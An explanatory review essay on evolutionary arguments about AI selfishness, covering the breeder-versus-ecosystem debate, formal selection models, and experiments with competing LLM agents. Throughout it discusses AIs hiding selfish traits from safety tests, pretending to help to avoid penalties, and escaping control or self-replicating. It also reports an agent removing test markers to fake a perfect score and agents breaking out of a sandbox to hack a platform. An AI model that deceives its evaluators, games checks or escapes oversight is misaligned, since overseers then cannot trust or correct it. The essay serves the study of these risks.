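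In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument had no model behind it. Evolutionary biology and economics have plenty of models, he wrote, so someone should build one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. He wanted it to include two facts. People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. People can also give an AI incentives to work well, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day, and can stop investing in one that shirks. Harris, and Lo and Zhao, have since supplied formal models of selection among AIs.

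### What breeding can do

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the fullest reply to Hendrycks. They point out that Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and that breeding meets them as easily as evolution in the wild does. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit it, and breeders kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them. This selection has produced meek, obedient animals.

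They argue that Hendrycks therefore uses two meanings of "natural selection". He relies on the minimal meaning to show that selection applies to AI, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on a narrower one, in which nobody with foresight does the selecting.

Their alternative comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several scales. In the most Darwinian cases, variation comes from small random changes, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans who reproduces. AI development differs on each count. Engineers make large changes on purpose. Companies borrow features from one another, so a system can inherit from several lineages. People decide which systems to train, release and retire.

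Not all of these differences make AI safer. Bacteria also borrow genes from unrelated lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, suggests that an AI might likewise find and adopt code that helps it survive, without waiting for a chance mutation. So the case that AI systems evolve like domesticated species rests mainly on who does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important difference.

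Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualify more fully. OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not arise from models competing in the wild. But domesticated animals can be dangerous, as dogs bred to fight show, and an army that keeps whichever drones kill most effectively is also selecting for dangerous traits.

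A clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish traits until after release. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so the scenario assumes the selfishness it should explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to grow slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

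That is a fair point about the origin of selfishness, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. Training might produce a few selfish systems for some other reason, such as rewarding high scores however the system gets them. Safety tests would then remove the systems that showed their selfishness and pass those that hid it. The remaining selfishness would be harder to find, even though selection had not created it.

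Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs began copying themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, they could evolve an animal-like drive to survive and dominate, and would be a grave danger. They would resemble feral animals, which have escaped domestication and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own evolution to chance, since they could plan it. That may be true, but a successor planned by an AI could be as bad for humans as one that evolved blindly.

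### Why a market is neither a farm nor a jungle

Most AI developers are companies, so much depends on whether market competition resembles evolution in the wild or domestication. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Passengers care about crashes, regulators investigate them, and an airline with a bad safety record loses business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics expected competition between suppliers to erode safety standards.

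Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from reactors and aircraft. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders worked with little understanding of heredity and still got roughly what they wanted, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

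In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he ignores the distinction between artificial and natural selection. A manager who must adopt the most competitive AI or go out of business has little choice, so competition determines which AI is adopted. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection.

Each side describes part of what a market does. A dog breeder decides which dogs mate, chooses the trait to breed for, and bears the consequences. In the AI market, developers decide which models to train, customers decide which ones make money, and the harm may fall on someone who did neither. Nobody chooses the direction in which the whole population changes, so the market differs from ordinary breeding. It also differs from wild selection, because customers can think ahead and refuse a product, ask for a guarantee, or vote for a law that changes which products are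 profitable.

Suppose companies can choose between two AI sales agents. One is honest. The other misleads one customer in a hundred and sells 5% more. Managers see only the sales figures, and each quarter they move spending towards the agent that sells more, so the ratio of dishonest to honest use grows by 5% a quarter and doubles in about 14 quarters, although no manager asked for a dishonest agent. Now suppose misled customers can sue, and the damages exceed the profit on the extra sales. The honest agent then spreads instead, even though the managers and the technology are the same.

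Market choice among AI systems resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people changed a breed without meaning to by favouring certain animals. But in a market, sellers also learn what buyers notice and can improve only that.

A market should therefore favour safe AI where the person choosing can see the danger and would suffer from it, as an airline passenger would. It should do much worse where the harm is hidden, delayed or falls on someone else. A user who enjoys a flattering chatbot chooses it freely and may never learn what harm its bad advice did. Aviation is thus a reasonable guide to AI products whose failures are public and badly hurt the buyer, but a poor guide to the AI market as a whole.

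### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the dispute reached *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), warned of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper is the source of the distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

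Evolution in an ecosystem can produce harmful behaviour without much intelligence. In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, parasites evolved among small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The rabies virus has no brain, but it manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

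They also think breeding AI systems is less safe than the comparison with farm animals suggests. Farmers have selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape human control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

Attempts at control could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it. Suppose a self-copying program has escaped, and one copy in 10,000 is a type that is harder to delete. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. The resistant type makes up about 20% of the population after two clean-ups and 93% after three.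 The summary therefore calls for humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of a letter he sent to *PNAS*, replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. The comparison supports his point about motives, but it doesn't address the ability to escape, because chess programs can only play chess. An agent that can write software and find security flaws has some of the skills an escape would require.

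Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves, as a step towards ecosystem conditions. Boudry answers that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. He seems to be right about this example, since the agents don't decide what counts as success.

Open-weight models are a harder case for Boudry. Anyone can download one, alter it and pass it on, which Müller and colleagues think looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry calls this breeding by many people at once, and notes that medieval farmers produced crops the same way, without a central programme. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dominant type. His argument holds for traits that suit only some owners, but a trait that helped a model survive under almost any owner, such as being hard to remove, could still spread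 everywhere.

Even if a developer breeds for docility, later users may breed for something else. Müller and colleagues give the examples of platforms selecting for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries selecting for offensive capability. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, where the purpose belongs to the people behind the product. This distinction affects which remedies are possible, because governments can regulate a tobacco company in ways they can't regulate a virus.

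### If some AIs escaped

Boudry expects that someone will eventually release self-copying AIs, by accident or on purpose, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AIs could help hunt down the feral ones.

The history of domestication gives this view some support. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can leave animals and plants badly suited to life in nature. AIs trained to be helpful might similarly keep some of that character after escaping. But the review adds that many domesticated species have gone wild anyway.

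The comparison with parasites is weaker. A parasite that kills off its hosts usually dies with them, so its dependence limits the damage. A feral AI would need chips and electricity, but it would need people only as long as people supplied them. Humans helped drive several large animals extinct. Boudry replies that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. That defence depends on the domesticated AIs being about as capable as the feral ones and staying loyal.

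Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-task test without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems' ability to replicate is growing. They cite experiments in which systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems spread by exploiting security flaws. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that a system able to copy itself could begin to evolve once it was outside human control.

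Boudry conceded the point about outward behaviour in a further essay. Dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either, and he allows that selecting AIs by outward behaviour carries some risk. But he argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's AIs have no stake in deceiving anyone, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, and selection has given them drives to do so. A language model takes its goals from users' prompts and has no such drive.

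Boudry's claim holds for a single conversation. Over several versions, developers keep the training methods that bring good scores and sales, so a deceptive habit that improved either could spread until somebody noticed it. An AI also doesn't need a survival drive to get past its owners' limits. Commenters on the essay cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, just to complete a task.

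### What the two sides disagree about

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution also harms people, and he blames it for keeping Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, from children who then went blind. But he is open to an exception for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

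The two sides therefore agree on the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Their attitudes to risk matter more for the wider proposal of absolute central control over copying, which would presumably end the release of open-weight models. The ban would not necessarily do so.

The larger disagreement is about facts, and it concerns the future more than the present. People still start most of the copying that matters, whether they work at a large company or download an open model at home, and Boudry is right that this is not yet wild evolution. Nobody knows whether people will keep that control as they select for more capable systems. Dairy cows and chess programs are poor guides, because neither combines growing general intelligence with access to the tools of its own reproduction.

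Rana and Singh propose a way to make part of this measurable. Before deploying a system of AI agents, its developer would check for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a human.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as agents rewriting or merging their own parts.
- Rewards, sales, test scores or the need to avoid deletion favour some versions over others.
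- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

An AI office assistant that rewrites its own instructions and keeps the changes that raise its score has inheritance, variation and selection, but it is still one system learning its job. If it also had a cloud account and permission to launch new versions of itself, it could become a lineage. Rana and Singh would forbid AIs from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry and make every version revocable.

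These tests are clearer than "breeder" and "ecosystem", though they leave some hard cases unresolved. A person who approves 1,000 new agents with one click has supervised their release only formally. The records also depend on operators being willing to keep them, and a criminal running a stolen model would not be willing.

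## Mathematical models of selection among AI lineages

The same arithmetic describes how one type of AI system displaces another, whether people breed the systems or they evolve more like wild species. Suppose 10% of the AI systems in use belong to one type and 90% to another, and people copy the rarer type 20% faster in each generation. After 12 generations the two types are about equally common, and after another 12 the type copied faster makes up about 90%.

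This calculation assumes that neither type changes and that the advantage stays constant. But AI systems may differ greatly from their predecessors, and their advantages depend partly on what people do, so a useful model has to let both the types and the advantage change.

### Selection and transmission

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolution, found an equation that separates two causes of change in a population. Let *z* be any measurable trait, such as how often an AI flatters its users. Let *w* be relative fitness, which is a system's fitness divided by the population's average. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

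Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures transmission, which is the average difference in the trait between systems and their successors, weighted by the number of successors each system leaves.

Suppose the faster-spreading type in the opening example always flatters its users (*z* = 1) and the other never does (*z* = 0). In one generation, selection raises the average from 0.100 to 0.118. If developers train the flatterers' successors to flatter 20% less, the average instead falls to 0.094, even though the flattering type is still spreading. A 15% reduction would exactly cancel the effect of selection. Developers can therefore hold back a trait that the market favours, but they have to be able to measure it and keep correcting it.

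The Price equation defines selection for any population of parents and offspring, living or not, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it to machine learning. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have criticized it as a truism, and Gardner replies that it is useful to someone still learning what selection is. A forecast for AI lineages also needs a theory of what determines fitness and how successors differ from their parents.

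If the trait is fitness itself and offspring exactly resemble their parents, the transmission term is zero. The average fitness then rises by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is never negative. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem gives little reassurance about AIs that redesign themselves, because their successors may be nothing like them.

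### AIs that design their successors

In Harris's model, humans only allocate compute, so they can refuse to run the successor that an AI program proposes, but they can't choose what it proposes. The possible designs form a branching tree, and no program appears on it twice. Because the population only moves outward along this tree, it can't settle into the kind of balance a biological species can reach, in which selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise. Species can reach that balance because biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible.

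Fitness doesn't have to rise on this tree. In the simplest case, the tree has no branches, and each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. With no other lines to replace it, this deteriorating line remains the whole population. An AI might design a worse successor if a temporary loss were a necessary step towards a later gain.

A program's long-term success depends on its whole line of descent. Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, which is the line's long-run growth factor per generation. If *F*<sub>s</sub> is the average fitness of a program's descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit, as *t* grows, of

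(*F*<sub>0</sub> × *F*<sub>1</sub> × … × *F*<sub>t−1</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.3. A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation, but B's is larger from the sixth generation onwards because the descendants' fitness determines each line's long-run growth rate. A company that kept whichever model performed best today could therefore discard the one that designs better successors.

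A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. If every line has a well-defined exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program shrinks towards a zero share of the population. Harris calls this "winnowing". If only one program in each generation keeps the highest exponent, nearly all programs in the distant future will descend from it.

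### Saving the best design so far

The population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition that Harris calls *η*-locking. Under this condition, every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies. Even if later designs are worse, locked copies of the best one so far keep multiplying at the same rate and outgrow all less fit programs.

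A weaker condition, that each program has a probability *η* of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least *η* times the maximum fitness. With *η* = 0.1 and a maximum fitness of 3, this lower bound is 0.3, a factor at which the population would decline rapidly.

Locked copies, which never change, eventually make up nearly all of the population. This does no harm in the model, where each program's fitness is constant. Outside the model, however, if people's needs changed, any improvement would have to come from the few programs still producing new designs.

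High fitness benefits people only if it correlates with usefulness. Under locking, the expected benefit to humans converges to the average benefit from programs of maximum fitness, as long as a bad program can do only limited harm. If one bad program could cause a catastrophe, the harm from a tiny remaining share of bad programs could outweigh the benefit from all the good ones.

### When deception adds to fitness

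Suppose humans give compute to AIs that seem useful, and an AI can seem useful by being capable or by deceiving its evaluators. Harris models fitness as the sum of these two contributions. If capability contributes up to 10 units and deception up to 3, only a program that is both fully capable and fully deceptive reaches the maximum of 13. With locking, the population converges on such programs.

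In this model, reducing the advantage of deception only delays the spread of deceptive programs. If 1% of programs are deceptive at the start and deception makes them spread 20% faster, they make up half of the population after about 25 generations. With a 2% advantage, this takes about 232 generations.

The result depends on the assumption that deception does not reduce capability. If the effort needed to gain one unit of fitness through deception could instead gain two through useful work, the fittest program would not deceive at all. The same would be true if evaluators caught deceptive programs and cut their compute often enough that deception lowered fitness on average.

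Harris suggests allocating compute by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. For example, a program can check whether a proof is valid, and an AI can't change the result by being persuasive. He acknowledges that AIs might still get high scores without doing what the test's designers intended, but there would be no selection specifically for deceiving human evaluators.

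That remaining weakness is serious because much of what people want from AI, such as tactful and honest advice, has no automatic test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* recounts a failure of this kind in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't) by removing the markers the test relied on.

The paper also shows mathematically why more capable AI would not fix a faulty test. In its model, AIs choose between two actions, one of which succeeds in 60% of generations and the other in 40%. All AIs face the same conditions, so a lineage whose members all choose one action dies out as soon as the other succeeds. The best policy is to choose the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%.

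In the paper's simulations, the population starts out with the wrong split, apart from one AI in 10,000. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss of growth. AIs that also learn, and that generate and test variants of themselves, take about six. If the test wrongly rewards a split of 55 to 45, those AIs converge on that split just as fast and stay there. The lineage with the right split would eventually outgrow them, but the model implies that, starting from one AI in 10,000, it would take about 1,800 generations on average to become as numerous. Testing more variants would only make the other AIs reach the wrong split sooner.

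### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao use the same idea of spreading risk to show how selection could favour AIs that help people. In their model, an AI either uses all its resources to copy itself or diverts a fraction *c* of them to helping humans. Helping gives a lineage no advantage by itself, because if helpful AIs make humanity richer and it builds more data centres, selfish lineages can use them too.

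In each generation, a shock such as a hardware failure or a flaw in shared software disables every AI at once with probability *p*. If humans preferentially restore the AIs that have helped them, helping works like insurance. It puts a lineage at a disadvantage in generations without a shock but makes it more likely to be restored after one.

Suppose helping reduces an AI's fitness by 10%, a shock comes once in 20 generations, humans restore every helpful AI and no others, and AIs can't restore themselves. The table compares lineages that devote different shares of their activity to helping. All sizes are relative to the size of a wholly selfish lineage just before the shock.

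| Share of activity that helps humans | Size after 19 normal generations | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The selfish lineage is by far the largest until the shock eliminates it. The lineage that helps half the time does best in the long run.

If humans give nothing except restoration after a shock, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

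*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Here *s* is the accuracy of targeting: humans restore a helpful AI with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. The ratio *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> compares how well AIs can restore themselves with how well humans can restore them.

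The fraction *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which is high when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. The next term subtracts the restoration that selfish AIs receive because of human mistakes, and the last term subtracts the protection that AIs can provide for themselves. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, perfect targeting of wholly dependent AIs gives a favoured share of 20%. If humans are right only 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If AIs can also restore themselves a tenth as well as humans can, it falls to about 4%.

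With the same *p* and *c*, selection therefore favours no helping if targeting is less than about 86% accurate, even when AIs depend entirely on humans. It also favours no helping once AIs can restore themselves about 20% as well as humans can, even when targeting is perfect.

AIs that sometimes help humans may still harm them on balance. If a selfish act does half as much harm as a helpful act does good, more than a third of acts must be helpful for the good to outweigh the harm. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, and selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. They warn against reading this figure as a probability, since nobody knows how often such shocks would occur.

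Rewards in normal times are more powerful than restoration. When humans gave the AIs they judged helpful a bonus worth 20% of normal earnings, the 2.4% rose to 36%. If targeting is 95% accurate and helping costs 10%, a bonus of about 11% is enough to make full-time helping the best strategy, however rare shocks are.

### How the incentive can disappear

Selection can make AI lineages less dependent on humans. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on its own backups and repair systems or on helping humans, who then help it recover. Selection favours whichever option gives more recovery for the same resources. Once self-repair becomes even slightly more efficient, the favoured share of resources spent on helping humans drops straight to zero.

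Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed amount of AI after each shock, a larger AI population gets less help per system. In the example with a 2% risk of a shock, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, the favoured share of helping is about 15% if AIs can initially restore themselves 5% as well as humans can. If the AI population then grows fivefold, the 5% becomes 25%, which is past the threshold, and the favoured share falls to zero.

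Accurate targeting is also hard to maintain, because checking which AIs are helpful takes effort and people who don't check may still get most of the benefits. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, unless they get enough private benefit from checking, which happens only once enough others check too. The model unrealistically treats checking as an inherited trait, although within a few years people can change their habits and governments can fund inspections through taxes. But free riding is a real problem among companies and countries, which may each prefer that someone else pay for the testing.

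The size of the human population also matters if more people can restore more AIs. When AIs can't recover without humans, they can't drive humanity to extinction in this model, because a shrinking humanity could repair fewer of them after each shock and their numbers would fall too. When they can recover alone, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks, and in 52% of them helping rose to the level humans needed within ten human generations. In the two runs they show in detail, early shocks helped humanity by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still catching up.

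### Penalties that favour pretence

Humans currently have more direct control, since they decide which systems may run. In another part of the model, humans restrict the copying of any AI they judge to be selfish. An AI can respond by helping, pretending to help, or copying itself somewhere beyond human control.

Suppose helping lowers an AI's reproduction rate by 10%, pretending lowers it by 15%, escaping lowers it by 20%, and human evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. The table shows how fast each type reproduces relative to a selfish AI that faces no penalty.

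| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Under a lighter penalty, selfishness is still an advantage. A heavier one does more harm to helpful AIs that evaluators misjudge, while AIs that successfully pretend to be helpful escape it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as a real example of the danger. AI models that were heavily penalised in training for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it.

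The upper limit exists because evaluators make errors. In this example, halving their error rate to 5% would remove the limit, so even a total ban on AIs judged selfish would favour real helpfulness. But if pretending to help were easier than helping, no penalty would work, however accurately evaluators judged the AIs that weren't pretending. Regulators would therefore gain more from tests that are accurate and hard to fool than from harsher punishments.

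Humans also need some independence from AI to enforce any penalty. Lo and Zhao estimate the share of this independence that selection among humans would preserve by dividing the probability that AI systems fail by the disadvantage of managing without them. If independence carries a 30% disadvantage and a failure occurs in 5% of human generations, that share is about 17%. More reliable AI would thus reduce people's ability to control it.

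### When controls end

Good behaviour that depends on controls may not last once the controls end. Suppose they end, humans no longer favour helpful AIs in any way, helpful AIs reproduce 5% less than selfish ones in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in each human one. A helpful lineage then shrinks by about 92% relative to a selfish one within one human generation.

The change is slower if humans keep preferentially restoring helpful AIs. In three sets of simulations by Lo and Zhao, helping averaged at least 87% of AI activity during the first human generation after controls ended, although selection favoured long-run levels between 20% and 48%. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach those levels. Decades of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that it would last.

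If a control period eliminated every selfish lineage, selection would at first have no selfish type to spread. New designs could soon introduce one, though. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a related paper on AIs that must choose between finishing a task and following rules of conduct, points out that an AI may learn a rule among humans and later train in a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks.

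### What the models leave out

The two models suit different periods. Harris assumes that humans allocate all compute, which is closer to the present, while Lo and Zhao allow AIs to recover and grow without human help. Harris also lets AIs invent new designs without limit, whereas selection in Lo and Zhao's model acts only on existing types of behaviour.

Neither model includes AIs that bargain, form coalitions or foresee selection and plan for it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* goes a little further, because its agents decide how many variants of themselves to test, though not what to aim for.

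Foresight could make the slow changes in these models much faster. In Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour worsens after controls end only as selfish types gradually outnumber the others. AIs that foresaw the end of controls could all help until then and stop on the same day. An AI that wanted to keep helping could also use foresight and refuse to design successors that lacked that aim.

Bargaining could also weaken the insurance argument. If a shock disabled only one lineage, other AIs might agree to restore it in return for the same service later. Humans would then compete with AIs to provide the insurance, and lineages would have less reason to help humans.

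### Whether one lineage takes over

In both models, one lineage or type tends to take over. In Harris's model, a lineage whose exponent exceeds that of all the others combined approaches 100% of the population. In Lo and Zhao's model, the type with the highest average growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, eventually outnumbers every other type by an arbitrarily large factor. A mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour can survive in their model, but within the winning type.

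A mixed population may still last a long time. In the insurance example, a lineage that helps 50% of the time grows only about 0.12% faster per generation than one that helps 40% of the time. If it starts at a tenth of the other's size, it needs about 1,900 generations on average to catch up, or about 475 years at three months per generation. Harris's model also allows endless reversals. If growth rates fluctuate over longer and longer periods, one lineage can repeatedly come close to taking over before another recovers.

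Competitors could coexist permanently if a type's advantage shrank as it became more common, an effect that neither model includes. Suppose the 20% advantage in the opening example declined steadily as the faster type spread, reaching zero at 60% of the population. That type's share would then settle at 60%. While humans still allocate compute, they could create this effect by giving less to any lineage that grows too large.

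The members of a lineage that takes over may act independently and compete with one another, so the lineage is not necessarily a singleton. Lo and Zhao find that if the members act as one, they can no longer help only part of the time, so selection favours either constant helping or none. Constant helping is then much harder to sustain. With a 2% risk of a shock, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, it stops being the best strategy once AIs can restore themselves about 0.6% as well as humans can, whereas independent AIs stop helping altogether at 20%.

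## Experiments with competing populations of AI agents

Mathematical models can show that one AI lineage would displace the others under stated assumptions, but they can't show whether real AI agents meet those assumptions. Since 2024, researchers have made groups of language models compete, copied or retrained the winners, and recorded what changed.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to natural selection. It placed 20 agents in a simulated market for 25 rounds. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

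Each agent started with 1,000 units. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt.

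Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan or scheme. Any change in the population had to come from which prompts survived or from a bias in the rewriting. To measure that bias, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and altered copies of randomly chosen agents took their place. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

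| | Market that fined errors | Market that charged for words | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

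When agents were fined for errors, the later prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. The later prompts for agents that were charged for words had lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Language models do hard arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so agents that stopped writing got the answers wrong.

Accuracy fell in that market because it correlates with length in this model, not because agents gained anything from being wrong. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as high in the neutral condition. A market that rewards one trait can therefore change another that it neither rewards nor penalizes.

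The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition would have been statistically significant on its own, but was not after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the 12 tests they ran. Claude may tend to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt, though ten runs are too few to be sure. This bias could explain part of the improvement in the market that fined errors, but probably less than half, because far fewer agents were replaced there and so Claude rewrote far fewer prompts. The collapse in the other market was the opposite of what the bias would produce.

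The collapse also depended on customers paying full price for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but point out that in some fields people can't check or don't bother. Their result applies best to those fields.

### How one founder took over

In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for words, all 20 final agents descended from just one of the original 20. This happened in none of the neutral runs.

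Some lineages die out by chance, as surnames do in a small village. If two random agents are replaced each round, a population of 20 takes about 180 rounds on average before everyone descends from one founder. The neutral runs lost founders at roughly the rate expected from chance. The market that charged for words replaced agents just as often, but selection usually left only one founder's descendants within 25 rounds. A run had about 50 replacements, enough to turn over the population only two and a half times.

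The market that fined errors also selected strongly but kept about five founders, probably because more of its agents could make a profit. An agent made money there if it was right more than 80% of the time, and most soon were. In the other market, an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make money, and even in the last round the average was 160. Agents kept going bankrupt, and the program kept copying the few that made a profit.

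The argument that many AIs are safer than one relies on their failures being independent. Competition can remove that independence even if no AI conquers the others, because the surviving rivals may all inherit the same flaw.

The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen elsewhere. Every new agent was a copy of an existing one, so the number of founders could only fall, whereas new companies can enter a real market with new designs. Letting only the top five agents have successors also sped this up. The final agents still had different prompts. But all 20 ran on the same model from the start, so counting founders overstates how much they differed.

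### Cooperation across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which agents, unlike those in the arithmetic market, dealt with one another. Twelve agents started with ten units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. All the agents would grow richer if they all gave, but each would do best by keeping its own units while the others gave.

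No two agents met twice, so a generous agent could be rewarded only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, and similar information about up to two earlier donors in the chain. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

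Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then collapsed. The successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the unsuccessful ones with 44% and 47%, so a small initial difference may have determined the outcome. Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up some of their own resources to punish a recipient. This option helped the Claude agents, which rarely used it, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources.

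All three models are now well out of date. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so the rise with Claude might have come from new agents writing more generous strategies regardless of who survived. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility.

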